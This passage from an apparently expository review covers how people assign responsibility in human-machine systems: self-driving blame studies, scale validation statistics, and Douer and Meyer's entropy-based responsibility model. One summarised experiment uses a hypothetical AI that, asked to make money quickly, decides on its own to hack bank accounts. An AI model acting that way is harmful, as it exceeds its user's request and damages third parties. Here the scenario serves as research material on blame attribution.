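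Participants held the driver mainly responsible, with ratings more than 50 points above those of the car and the manufacturer in the statistical model. They recognized that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to take over, yet rated them more responsible than attentive drivers. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. Participants also did not hold the car or the manufacturer more responsible when the driver was less able to act.

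Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because research on automation shows that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and can lose concentration without noticing. Their argument is strongest for the daydreaming drivers, since a driver who chooses to read the news has caused her own inability to respond, much like Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy.

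The wording of the question also allows a more charitable view of the participants. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked a broad question so that people could consider legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Many participants explained their answers by writing that the driver was supposed to supervise the car or had chosen to use it, which are partly claims about duty. A participant could give a high rating because watching the road was the driver's job, while accepting that hardly anyone could have done it well. A separate item about blame would have shown how many people held this view.

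### Whether blaming one party protects another

Although nobody in the driving study shifted responsibility to the manufacturer, other experiments have found that blame for one party can reduce blame for another. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed a party that had broken a rule or standard more than one that had not, and this difference was similar for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

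This may explain why the driving study found no shift. The manufacturer in that story had done nothing obviously wrong, apart from selling a car that sometimes needed help. Participants may need a reason to blame someone else before they excuse the driver.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provided such a reason. In the basic story, a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack bank accounts. In a later experiment, the story also mentioned a developer who had failed to run adequate security tests. Another version divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100.

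| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| User, AI and careless developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User and AI in two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | – |

Adding the developer lowered the user's rating by 13 points, even though participants also learned in this version that the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge other humans.

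Their results don't support this conclusion very well. The drop in the user's blame was only just significant and not significantly larger than the drop in the AI's. Dividing the AI into two parts reduced the user's blame by 21 points without adding a human. A simpler explanation is that people blame the user less when the story describes more parties that contributed to the harm. When the user had explicitly ordered the AI to hack the bank, however, his blame rating was about 87 with or without the careless developer.

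These ratings are not shares of a fixed amount. The averages add up to about 123 for the user and the AI, and to 187 when the developer is included. Longin and colleagues also found that when the cars did not crash, switching the driving assistant on raised its rating about three times as much as it lowered the driver's. A slider dividing responsibility between the two would have forced these changes to be equal, and a researcher would have misread the large credit given to the assistant as an equally large drop in the driver's responsibility.

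Liu and Li report a correlation of −.57 between the ratings of the reviewer and those of the AI, but most of it comes from the stories, since each version that gave the AI more to do also gave the reviewer less. The averages and standard deviations they report imply a correlation of only about −.1 among people who read the same version, so the −.57 is not strong evidence that blame moves from one to the other. To test whether blaming the machine reduces blame for the human, researchers need to vary what the machine did wrong and keep the human's part the same.

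Compensation between parties may depend on there being harm to divide. *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions*, an article from LMU Munich, describes experiments without machines. People assigned less punishment to members of a group that had caused a death than to someone who had done so alone. For failed murder attempts, they punished group members and lone offenders equally. The suggested explanation is that people divide the damage according to how much they think each person contributed. If so, a loan officer who blames the system might feel less to blame for the baker's lost contract but just as obliged to check the next application.

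### Choosing the format and the parties

To find out whether overseers feel less responsible when a machine joins them, a researcher should have them rate their own responsibility on a separate scale, as the drone study did, rather than on a slider, which cannot measure this. Ideally, some participants would work alone, some with the machine and some with a human partner. Separate ratings are also better for finding out whether blame moves between parties, because on a slider, blaming one party more always means blaming the other less.

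Sliders and percentages are suitable when people have to divide something. If the bank and the software company must share the cost of compensating the baker, it makes sense to ask what percentage each should pay. A slider can also force people to choose between two parties they would otherwise rate equally. A researcher interested in both levels and shares can ask for separate ratings first and a division afterwards. If there is time for only one format, separate ratings are safer, because the researcher can calculate shares from them but can't tell from a slider position how responsible someone felt.

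Whether a study needs a rating for the developer depends on the research question. A study of the responsibility gap should include one, because low ratings for both the overseer and the machine don't show a gap if people hold the developer responsible. In the hacking story, the developer received the highest blame rating of the three when the user had meant no harm, and Joo's participants assigned three quarters of the responsibility to the programmer and the company together. Participants who blame the developer can't express that on a slider from "me" to "the system". They might move it toward the system as the nearest substitute, or leave it in the middle.

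A study that only tracks how responsible overseers feel doesn't need a rating for the developer. Including one may change the result if thinking about a careless company makes overseers feel less responsible. The researcher can reduce this risk by asking overseers about themselves first, on a page that doesn't mention anyone else.

The parties should also be the same in every condition. This is difficult when the comparison is with a human colleague, who has no developer. In the lending case, the researcher could replace the developer with the bank, which chose the software in one condition and hired the colleague in the other.

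## Testing whether a scale measures what it claims

Separate ratings for the officer and the system are only useful if people understand the items as the researcher intended. When a score combines several items, psychologists can check this with a series of tests, but researchers who study people and robots often skip them. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of papers from two robotics conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 889 papers that used scales, 815 (92%) used custom ones, meaning the researchers wrote or altered the items without validating the result. The three sliders in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, adapted from two earlier studies, are an example of a custom scale.

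Suppose a researcher wants a validated twelve-item scale for bank employees who work with the matching system. Three items are about the employee's own duty, three are about her own blame, and the other six are the same items reworded for the system. For example, "It was my job to make sure the refusal was correct" is paired with "It was the system's job to make sure the refusal was correct," and "I deserve blame for the refusal" with "The system deserves blame for the refusal." Because some items will fail, *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) recommends starting with at least twice as many as the finished scale needs, which here means at least 24.

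### Experts and interviews

Before collecting any ratings, the researcher shows the draft to experts who did not write it. Boateng and colleagues report that researchers typically use five to seven experts. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, suggest three to ten, including specialists in the subject and in questionnaire methods. For this scale, the panel might include a philosopher and an experienced loan officer.

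The experts can sort the 24 items into four piles (one's own duty, one's own blame, the system's duty and the system's blame) without knowing where the researcher would put them. If two experts agree on 20 items, their raw agreement is 83%. They would agree on about 25% by guessing, which the researcher can correct for by calculating Cohen's kappa: (0.833 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.78. The four items they disagree about matter more than kappa. For example, "I should answer for the refusal" could plausibly go under duty or blame, or under neither because it is about accountability.

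Experts know what the items are supposed to mean, so the researcher also needs to interview people like the future respondents. Boateng and colleagues recommend doing 5 to 15 interviews in two or three rounds and revising the items between rounds. An officer might restate "The system deserves blame for the refusal" as "The system got it wrong." She would then be answering a question about cause or malfunction, and later statistical tests might not reveal the misreading.

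Some people will find the machine items absurd. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in questionnaires about trust in robots by letting people flag items that did not seem to apply. They also point out that asking whether a robot is truthful may suggest to people that robots can be truthful. Asking whether software deserves blame could likewise suggest that it can. If a third of the officers flag the blame item for the system and none flag it for themselves, that difference is a finding in its own right, separate from their average ratings.

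### Finding groups of items and confirming them

The next step is to give all 24 items to a large sample. A common rule is ten people per item, or 240 here, though Boateng and colleagues say that no single ratio suits every study and that larger samples are always better.

Exploratory factor analysis uses the correlations between all the items to find a few underlying factors that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. Each item has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the two are related. A loading of 0.30 means that the factor accounts for only 9% of the variation in the item (0.30 squared), and researchers are often advised to keep items that load at 0.40 or more. The researcher hopes to find four factors, matching the four piles. She might instead find that duty and blame for the system form a single factor, perhaps because many people gave 1 to every statement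 that treated software as responsible.

A factor found this way may reflect chance patterns in one sample. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in a new sample. Two common measures of fit are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be 0.06 or lower, and the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be 0.95 or higher.

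Factors found in an exploratory analysis sometimes fit a new sample poorly. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, 2024) reviews 27 instruments for social and domestic robots. One was designed to measure how capable people feel of dealing with robots. An exploratory analysis had produced two factors, both with high internal consistency, but the two-factor version fit a new German sample poorly (RMSEA 0.097, CFI 0.84). The developers removed items and chose a one-factor version, which fit much better (RMSEA 0.066, CFI 0.95) and also fit well in English. Another scale, for the social perception of robots, had three factors in the exploratory analysis, but the three-factor version fit even worse than the first scale's two-factor version (RMSEA 0.101, CFI 0.80). Researchers who had stopped after the exploratory analysis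 would have reported scores for factors that other people's answers did not support.

Two samples of 200 or more are hard to find among employees who use the same system. The researcher could recruit at several banks, or test the items on people doing a simulated version of the job. If she used a simulation, she would still need to check that the items work for real loan officers.

### Reliability and what it leaves out

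Researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. For items with similar spreads, it depends on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three items with an average correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Six such items would give 0.86. Many researchers accept 0.70, although Boateng and colleagues prefer higher values.

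A high alpha does not show that all the items measure the same thing. Suppose the researcher combines the three duty items and three blame items about the employee herself. Items within each group correlate at 0.7, but the duty items do not correlate with the blame items. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is then 0.28, and alpha is 0.70. The scale would pass the usual threshold even though its total score mixed two unrelated feelings.

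A scale can have a high alpha even when its components respond differently to the same change. In *Toward RAPS*, Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote 15 items about how autonomous a robot seems, covering its abilities to sense, plan, act, pursue goals and operate without outside control. Alpha was 0.93 in an experiment with 76 people. But when the robot asked for more or less guidance, ratings for planning, acting and outside control changed clearly, while ratings for sensing and goals did not. The overall score did not show this difference. They call their validation preliminary and say that expert review and tests of the scale's dimensions remain to be done.

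Alpha may also be the wrong statistic. Stefana and colleagues distinguish a scale, whose items are all signs of one underlying thing, from an index, whose items are the components that make something up. Three different statements about blame form a scale if feeling blameworthy leads an officer to agree with all of them. Philosophers usually treat control, knowledge and having contributed as conditions of moral responsibility, and a person can meet one without meeting the others. A researcher who combines them is therefore building an index, and a low alpha would be no reason to drop any of them. She would instead have to justify how she combines them. An average, for instance, lets a high rating for contribution make up for a complete lack of knowledge, which most philosophers would reject.

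Test-retest reliability is the consistency of people's answers over time. The review by Vagnetti and colleagues includes a questionnaire about older people's needs regarding robots, which 125 people answered twice, two weeks apart. Agreement between their answers ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the subscales. This method suits a general sense of duty better than blame for one refusal, because an officer who hears in the meantime that the baker lost his contract may have a good reason to change her answer.

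### Related measures and behavior

A valid scale should correlate with measures of similar things and much less with measures of different things. Vagnetti and colleagues expected correlations of at least 0.50 for measures of similar things and 0.30 to 0.50 for measures of related but different things. The self-blame items should correlate strongly with an existing measure of guilt about the same event, and the duty items should correlate moderately with conscientiousness. The system-blame items should correlate only weakly, if at all, with how pleasant the officer finds the software. The researcher should write down these predictions before looking at the data, because almost any correlation can seem reasonable afterwards.

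The scale should also predict behavior if the bank wants to use it for that purpose. The officers could rate their duty on Monday, and the researcher could then record how many of the false matches planted in that week's drafts each of them catches. Both measures contain random error, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the behavior measure)

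Suppose the true correlation is 0.40, the duty scale has a reliability of 0.75, and the count of caught errors has a reliability of 0.60 because each officer sees only a few. The square root of 0.75 × 0.60 is 0.67, and multiplying this by 0.40 gives an expected observed correlation of about 0.27.

Detecting the weaker correlation requires a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher would need about 107 officers with these reliabilities, compared with about 47 if both measures were perfectly reliable. A study of 50 officers that found no significant correlation would therefore be weak evidence that felt duty and checking are unrelated.

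| Change to the study | Reliability of the scale | Reliability of the behavior measure | Expected correlation | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 107 |
| Six duty items instead of three | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 93 |
| Twice as many planted errors | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 85 |

Doubling the number of planted errors helps more than doubling the number of items, because the behavior measure was less reliable than the scale. But more planted errors may make officers suspicious, while answering three more questions takes less than a minute.

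If the correlation is weak even in a large study, the scale may still be valid, because an officer can feel a strong duty to check but have only twenty seconds to do it. The result would show that the scale poorly predicts who catches errors at that bank, not that it fails to measure felt duty.

### Whether "responsible" means the same for both parties

Suppose the officers' average score is 4.8 for themselves and 3.9 for the system. To conclude that they hold themselves more responsible, the researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that the items work the same way for both parties. Researchers test it in stages, and the first three matter most here:

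| Level | What has to be the same | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings | How the scores relate to other measures |
| Scalar | The ratings people give when the underlying level is the same | Average scores |

*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports such a test for three language versions of one scale. The versions reached the configural and metric levels but not the scalar one. Researchers could therefore study how perceived transparency relates to trust in each language, but they could not conclude from a higher average in one language that its speakers find robots more transparent.

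A scalar failure could easily occur between ratings of oneself and ratings of a machine. An officer might hold herself and the system equally to blame, but rate the system 1.5 points lower on the item containing "deserves" because the word seems odd when applied to software. On a three-item scale, this would lower the system's average by half a point, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that she blamed the system less than herself.

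The bail surveys by Lima and colleagues provide some evidence against invariance. Respondents rated humans higher than AI programs on duties and skills but not on cause or blame. If all these items measured a single kind of responsibility and worked the same way for both, humans should have scored higher on every item, though not necessarily by the same amount. An average of all the items would mean something different for a human judge than for a program. Measuring duty and blame separately removes this problem, but people could still understand "blame" differently when the target is software.

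Statistical tests can miss that kind of difference because they detect items that behave differently from the rest of the scale. If officers read every blame item about the system as a question about cause, all the items shift together, and the scale may still pass the tests. Only the interviews, or experiments that vary cause and fault separately, could reveal the change in meaning.

One way to make two parties comparable is to ask only about qualities both can have. *Mortal vs. Machine* does this with a scale for trust in humans and robots. The scale covers ability and shared values but leaves out benevolence, on the grounds that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill. The equivalent for moral responsibility would be to drop the items about blame and keep those about duty and cause. The remaining items might be comparable, but they would no longer address whether anybody deserves blame,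 the question that divides philosophers.

If scalar invariance fails, Stefana and colleagues recommend the alignment method, which estimates averages while allowing some items to work differently. A simpler option is to compare each party with itself instead of with the other, for example by testing whether officers' ratings of themselves fall after the bank installs the system. This assumes that "my job" means the same before and after, which is easier to defend than assuming that blame means the same for a person and a program.

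Researchers rarely run these tests. Vagnetti and colleagues reviewed 27 instruments and list a test of measurement invariance for only one, a four-item scale of children's willingness to use a robot. That test compared boys and girls in a sample of 87. Researchers compared two other instruments across cultures, but the reviewers rated the results insufficient.

### How the existing scales do

Saad and colleagues rate scales with a checklist of 13 yes-or-no questions. Three concern the definition of the concept and the writing of the items, seven concern how the developers tested and selected them, and three ask whether the developers reported tests of factor structure, reliability and validity. The database's entries for the three scales about machines described earlier give these results:

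| Scale | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived Moral Agency | 11 of 13 (85%) | Fewer than ten people per initial item; loadings not given for all items |
| Robot Rights and Responsibilities | 11 of 13 (85%) | Fewer than ten people per initial item; final items do not capture the concept as defined |
| Perceived Agency | 13 of 13 (100%) | None |

The HRI Scale Database does not explain why the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale lost a second point. A likely reason is that the definition quoted there mentions only attitudes to robots' entitlement to rights, while 11 of the 30 items are about responsibilities or capabilities. This lost point is less certain than the one for sample size. When Saad and colleagues compared independent ratings for 30% of the scales, the raters agreed about 85% of the time and disagreed most often about whether items matched a concept. According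 to the database, a lost point can also mean that the developers did a test but did not report it.

A high rating means the developers followed good procedures, and Saad and colleagues advise against choosing a scale by its rating alone. The Perceived Agency scale has a perfect score but is the wrong choice for measuring blame. Its wording fits a robot, a fictional character or a person, but the checklist does not require evidence that scores for these targets are comparable. It also does not require interviews with respondents or evidence that scores relate to behavior. A developer can earn the validity point with any of several tests, and the HRI Scale Database's glossary defines predictive validity as predicting scores on another scale taken later. The Perceived Moral Agency scale also earned the point, although Manoli and colleagues found correlations suggesting that its scores partly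 reflect approval.

As of December 2026, no validated scale appears to measure moral responsibility for both oneself and a machine. The HRI Scale Database groups 53 scales under 12 headings, but responsibility isn't one of them. The closest match there is the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, which has five items about robots' duties but none about the respondent's own. A researcher who combined those five items with a trait measure such as the Moral Agency Scale or the Responsibility Questionnaire would be comparing a person's general character with how robots in general should behave. For now, matched items about a single event are a better choice, provided the researcher doesn't present them as an established scale.

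### Common faults and how to spot them

Outcome bias occurs when a good or bad result changes answers that should not depend on it. In the bail surveys, respondents gave higher ratings for task, authority, skill and obligation when the defendant did not reoffend. Success may be some evidence of skill, but it cannot change whether protecting the defendant's rights was somebody's task, because that was settled beforehand. A researcher can test for this bias by describing the same conduct to everyone, randomly varying the outcome, and checking whether the duty ratings change. A change in blame ratings is harder to call a bias, because philosophers disagree about whether luck can affect how much blame a person deserves.

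People may also answer in a way that makes them look good. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, who attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. They may have sincerely believed this, but researchers still can't treat answers about machines as neutral when the respondent has something to lose. Respondents can also rate themselves too highly, for instance when an officer expects her manager to read her answers about her sense of duty. One sign of this bias is that ratings change when answers are anonymous. Another is that nearly everyone gives the highest rating for duty, which also means the item can't distinguish careful officers from careless ones.

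Hypothetical cases let researchers control the details, but people may predict their own feelings badly, and the cases can omit what matters most for oversight. For example, respondents in the bail surveys never rated an adviser whose judge had checked the advice and rejected it, because the court records did not show what the real judges had decided. To test whether hypothetical answers match those given after real experience, researchers can give the same items to people who have read about a task and people who have just done it. If the groups differ in how the machine affects their answers, and not just in their overall ratings, researchers should not apply the hypothetical results to real overseers.

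Items that combine two questions are easier to find, often by looking for "and" or "or". One item in the HRI Scale Database says that robots should have full access to and control over their own programming, but a respondent may want to grant access without control. Another, in the database's entry for Perceived Agency, combines planning a menu, cooking and hosting a dinner party, which a chatbot without a body could do only in part. In interviews, people tend to ask which part of such an item they should answer. In the ratings, people who agree with one half and reject the other may choose a middling answer. "I was in charge of the refusal and deserve blame for it" has the same problem, which can be fixed by splitting it into two items.

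## Comparing felt responsibility with a person's contribution

Even a well-tested scale shows only how responsible people feel. To check whether that feeling matches their contribution, researchers need a second measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineering researchers at Tel Aviv University, developed one for causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They measure a person's responsibility as the share of the outcome that she alone contributes. That share is zero if an outsider could predict everything she does from the machine's output.

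### The formula

The model measures unpredictability with entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about what will happen, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the person's action and *p* is the probability of each action she might take, then

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Conditional entropy, *H*(*X*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once somebody knows *Y*. Here *Y* is the machine's classification, and the person's share is

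Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing half of all applications, and the loan officer follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it decides. She then refuses half of the applicants, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Somebody who knows the recommendation is much less uncertain about her decision:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

Her score is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47. An officer who always follows the system scores 0, and one whose decisions are unrelated to its recommendations scores 1.

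She overrode the system in only one case out of ten but scored 0.47, so the score is not the percentage of cases she decided. It rises steeply with the first few overrides. In this example, the score is 0.08 if she follows the system 99% of the time, 0.29 at 95%, and 0.72 at 80%.

To calculate the score from a table of counts, a researcher can use *H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two variables together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) mistakenly prints the last term as *H*(*X*). The error makes no difference in the example above, where *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both 1 bit. But if the officer overturned half of the recommended refusals and none of the recommended approvals, her score would be 0.62, and the misprinted formula would give 0.85.

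This formula applies to a machine that classifies cases and a person who makes the final decision. The full model also covers machines that gather information, choose actions or carry them out. It replaces the person's action with the action finally taken, and measures how much uncertainty about that action remains once everything on the machine's side is known. An officer whose clicks change nothing therefore has a share of zero, even if she clicks "reject" half the time.

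Douer and Meyer calculate the person's share in two ways. Theoretical responsibility is the share that a perfectly rational person would have if she knew exactly how accurate she and the machine were. Measured responsibility is the share calculated from what people do. Douer and Meyer compare both with subjective responsibility, which is an average of people's ratings of their own contribution.

### Sorting items with a weak or a strong aid

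In the first experiment by Douer and Meyer, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and 40% of the items were defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of defective and intact items overlapped. A square on the screen turned red if an automated aid classified the item as defective and green if it did not. Participants then accepted or rejected the item. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They sorted 100 items with each of two aids.

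Half of the participants were weak sorters, for whom the average heights of intact and defective items were one standard deviation apart. For the strong sorters, the averages were 2.3 standard deviations apart, which made the task much easier. The two aids differed in the same way, and the weak aid classified 69% of items correctly and the strong aid 87%.

| Sorter and aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective rating (1–7) |
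|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sorter, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak sorter, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong sorter, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong sorter, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

As the model predicts, people contributed less when the aid was better and more when they were better themselves. The model was far off in the second row, where weak sorters with the strong aid should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, which made their work worse. Their ability to tell intact from defective items was 2.0 standard deviations with the aid's help, while the aid alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colored square.

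Douer and Meyer explain this as overconfidence. However, participants rated the strong aid as more accurate than the weak one, and weak sorters rated their own ability lower than strong sorters did. They may have known which was better without knowing by how much. The instructions may also have encouraged them to interfere by describing their mission as rating and comparing two aids the factory might buy. Someone testing an aid has a reason to keep checking it against their own judgment.

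### An aid with different priorities

The second experiment shows that a person's share depends on the aid's threshold as well as on accuracy. All 30 participants were weak sorters, and both aids could distinguish the items as well as the strong aid in the first experiment. One used a threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other was set to strongly prioritize catching defects, so it flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the intact ones. An item was almost certainly intact when this aid showed a green square, but only 51% of the items with a red square were defective, so participants had to judge those more or less alone.

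| Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that suits the payoffs | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Overcautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

With the matching aid, participants again contributed far more than they should have, almost exactly as much as in the first experiment. With the overcautious aid, they came closer to the theoretical share. They handled the red signals nearly as well as possible but trusted the green ones too little.

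A bank could change how much its loan officers contribute by changing the threshold at which its software flags applications, even if the software got no better or worse at recognizing bad debts. If the software flagged every application with the slightest irregularity, the officers would have to sort the flagged ones themselves. They would have less to add if the bank raised the threshold. A fall in the officers' measured share after a software update could therefore come from either better software or a higher threshold.

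### What the ratings measure

Across the six combinations of sorter and aid in the two experiments, the average measured share correlated at .98 with the theoretical share and at .94 with the average subjective rating. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately.

A correlation of .98 means only that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so the errors can still be large. The theoretical shares run from 12% to 87%, but the measured ones run only from 43% to 85%. For the ratings, we can't tell whether people got the level right, because nobody knows what percentage a 2.5 out of 7 stands for. Douer and Meyer put both measures on a common scale before comparing them, which removes any overall tendency to claim too much or too little.

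Both figures also come from six group averages. People reported contributing less in situations where people did contribute less, but the averages don't show whether, among thirty people using the same aid, those who contributed most also gave the highest ratings. A bank would need such evidence about individuals to use ratings to find officers who sign without thinking.

A further analysis suggests that participants were judging the aid more than themselves. In the second experiment, people's beliefs about the aid's ability accounted for about three quarters of the indirect effect of its threshold on the ratings, and their measured contribution accounted for most of the rest. Participants may have reasoned that such a good aid must have done most of the work. However, Douer and Meyer did not vary these beliefs independently, and people rated the aid's ability and their own contribution in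 the same questionnaire, so the answers may have influenced each other.

There is a bigger problem with treating the ratings as felt responsibility. The score averages three items:

- whether the participant used the aid's indications to select an action (reversed);
- whether she relied on them more than on her own ability (reversed);
- whether the aid contributed little, so that she could have done about as well without it.

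The items have good internal consistency (.87 in the first experiment and .82 in the second). But they are about reliance, and none of them mentions responsibility, blame or duty. The loan officer could truthfully report that she relied on the system for nearly everything and still feel terrible about the baker.

Only one other item used the word "responsible": "When aided by this alert system, the human remains responsible for the classification process." In the second experiment, participants' average answer to this item was 4.0 for the matching aid, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.3. For the overcautious aid, the averages were 5.2 for responsibility and 4.2 for contribution. People who thought they had contributed very little did not conclude that the human had little responsibility. This is the two experiments' most interesting result on felt responsibility, but it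 rests on a single item, and "responsible" could refer to the inspector's job as easily as to her moral responsibility.

The 2019 version of the paper instead treats the item about "the human" as a rating of another person and concludes that people hold others more responsible than themselves. This would resemble the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character instead of their situation. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the items about oneself asked a different question and participants could also have taken "the human" to include themselves. A later version of the paper drops the claim and reports that the two sets of ratings followed the same pattern.

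### Observers and managers

The comparison is fairer when both people see the same items. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had 30 pairs of engineering students do the sorting task. One person sorted the items as a weak sorter, first with one aid and then with the other, while the second sat behind and watched. Both then rated how much the sorter had relied on the aid.

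| Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Sorters' rating (1–7) | Observers' rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 69% | 81% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Strong | 12% | 49% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Observers' ratings differed less between the strong and weak aids than the sorters' own ratings did. Observers assigned the sorter more responsibility than she claimed when the aid was strong and slightly less when it was weak. Their ratings were not higher overall. An onlooker who sees a person click every time may find it hard to notice that the machine is contributing more than she is.

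This paper also reports how often sorters rejected items after each signal. The average rates imply that sorters departed from the strong aid on about 15% of items and were right in only about three out of ten of those cases, so their measured share of 49% came mostly from mistakes. They classified roughly 81% of the items correctly, compared with 87% if they had always followed the aid.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a full container is empty. If the operator believes the false alert, he ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can instead leave the control room and climb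 up to look, but if the alert is correct, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty 99.8% of the time, a figure based on the operators' own estimate of how well they remember which containers they have filled. In that case, checking would cost an average of about 748 shekels in lost production, compared with about 11 shekels in lost milk from flushing. A rational operator should therefore always press the button, so his theoretical share is zero.

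Douer and colleagues then asked five employees about an invented incident in which an operator had complied with a false alert and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The control room operator thought the man had acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, checked it and found that it was correct. Three of the five held him responsible for the delay.

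Five people at one factory are too few to support any general claim, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They still see a risk that managers will blame workers who were right to trust a machine. The risk is plausible. For instance, the supervisor argued that the operator could have called him, but calling about every alert would have saved only about 1.3 shekels on average. It is less clear that the managers misjudged the operator's causal responsibility. They rated how "responsible for the losses" the operator was, and a person who presses the button that pours detergent into the milk has caused the loss in the ordinary sense. They may also have meant that preventing such losses was the operator's job.

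### A single past event

The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much a person contributed to a single decision, which is what inquiries usually concern. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the example of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorized deals in 2011 after staff failed to act on a warning from its internal systems. The paper proposes two measures for such cases.

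One is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely each possible state of the world was, based on the machine's output alone, on the person's own observations alone, and on both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the machine's, the smaller the person's share:

share = *D*(combined, machine) ÷ [*D*(combined, machine) + *D*(combined, person)]

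*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given the combined estimate. It is the exponential of the action's expected value divided by the exponential of the best action's expected value, so the best action always scores 1.

In the paper's example, a system warns of a rare event. The warning alone would put the event's probability at 72%. The person has seen strong evidence against the event, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Together they put it at 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person supplied 79% of the information. Ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for heeding it, so her decision to ignore it is entirely reasonable. The event happens anyway, and she loses 20 points.

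Separating a bad result from a bad decision in this way would be useful to an inquiry, but the reasonableness score has the technical weakness that it depends on the units used for the payoffs. An action worth half a point less than the best one scores 0.61. If the investigator counts in tenths of a point, the same action is worth five units less and scores 0.007.

A more serious weakness is that both measures take what the person knew when she decided as given. The loan officer who refused the baker had not opened his credit file, so she had no observations of her own and her share of the information was zero. If the system is usually right, approving its draft was also perfectly reasonable given what she knew. A colleague who opened the file, saw the different date of birth and approved the refusal anyway would have a larger share and a low score for reasonableness. That seems right for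 the colleague, but the officer would escape criticism because she had not opened the file, which is a poor excuse.

### What a high or low score can hide

The main measure has a similar problem. It measures how much a person's decisions vary independently of the machine's output, but quite different kinds of conduct produce the same amount of variation. In the invented cases below, the system again recommends refusing half of the applications.

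| What the loan officer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Signs every draft without reading it | 0 |
| Opens every file and finds the system right every time | 0 |
| Opens every file and corrects the 1% of drafts that are wrong | 0.08 |
| Signs without reading and clicks the wrong button 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| Always does the opposite of what the system recommends | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
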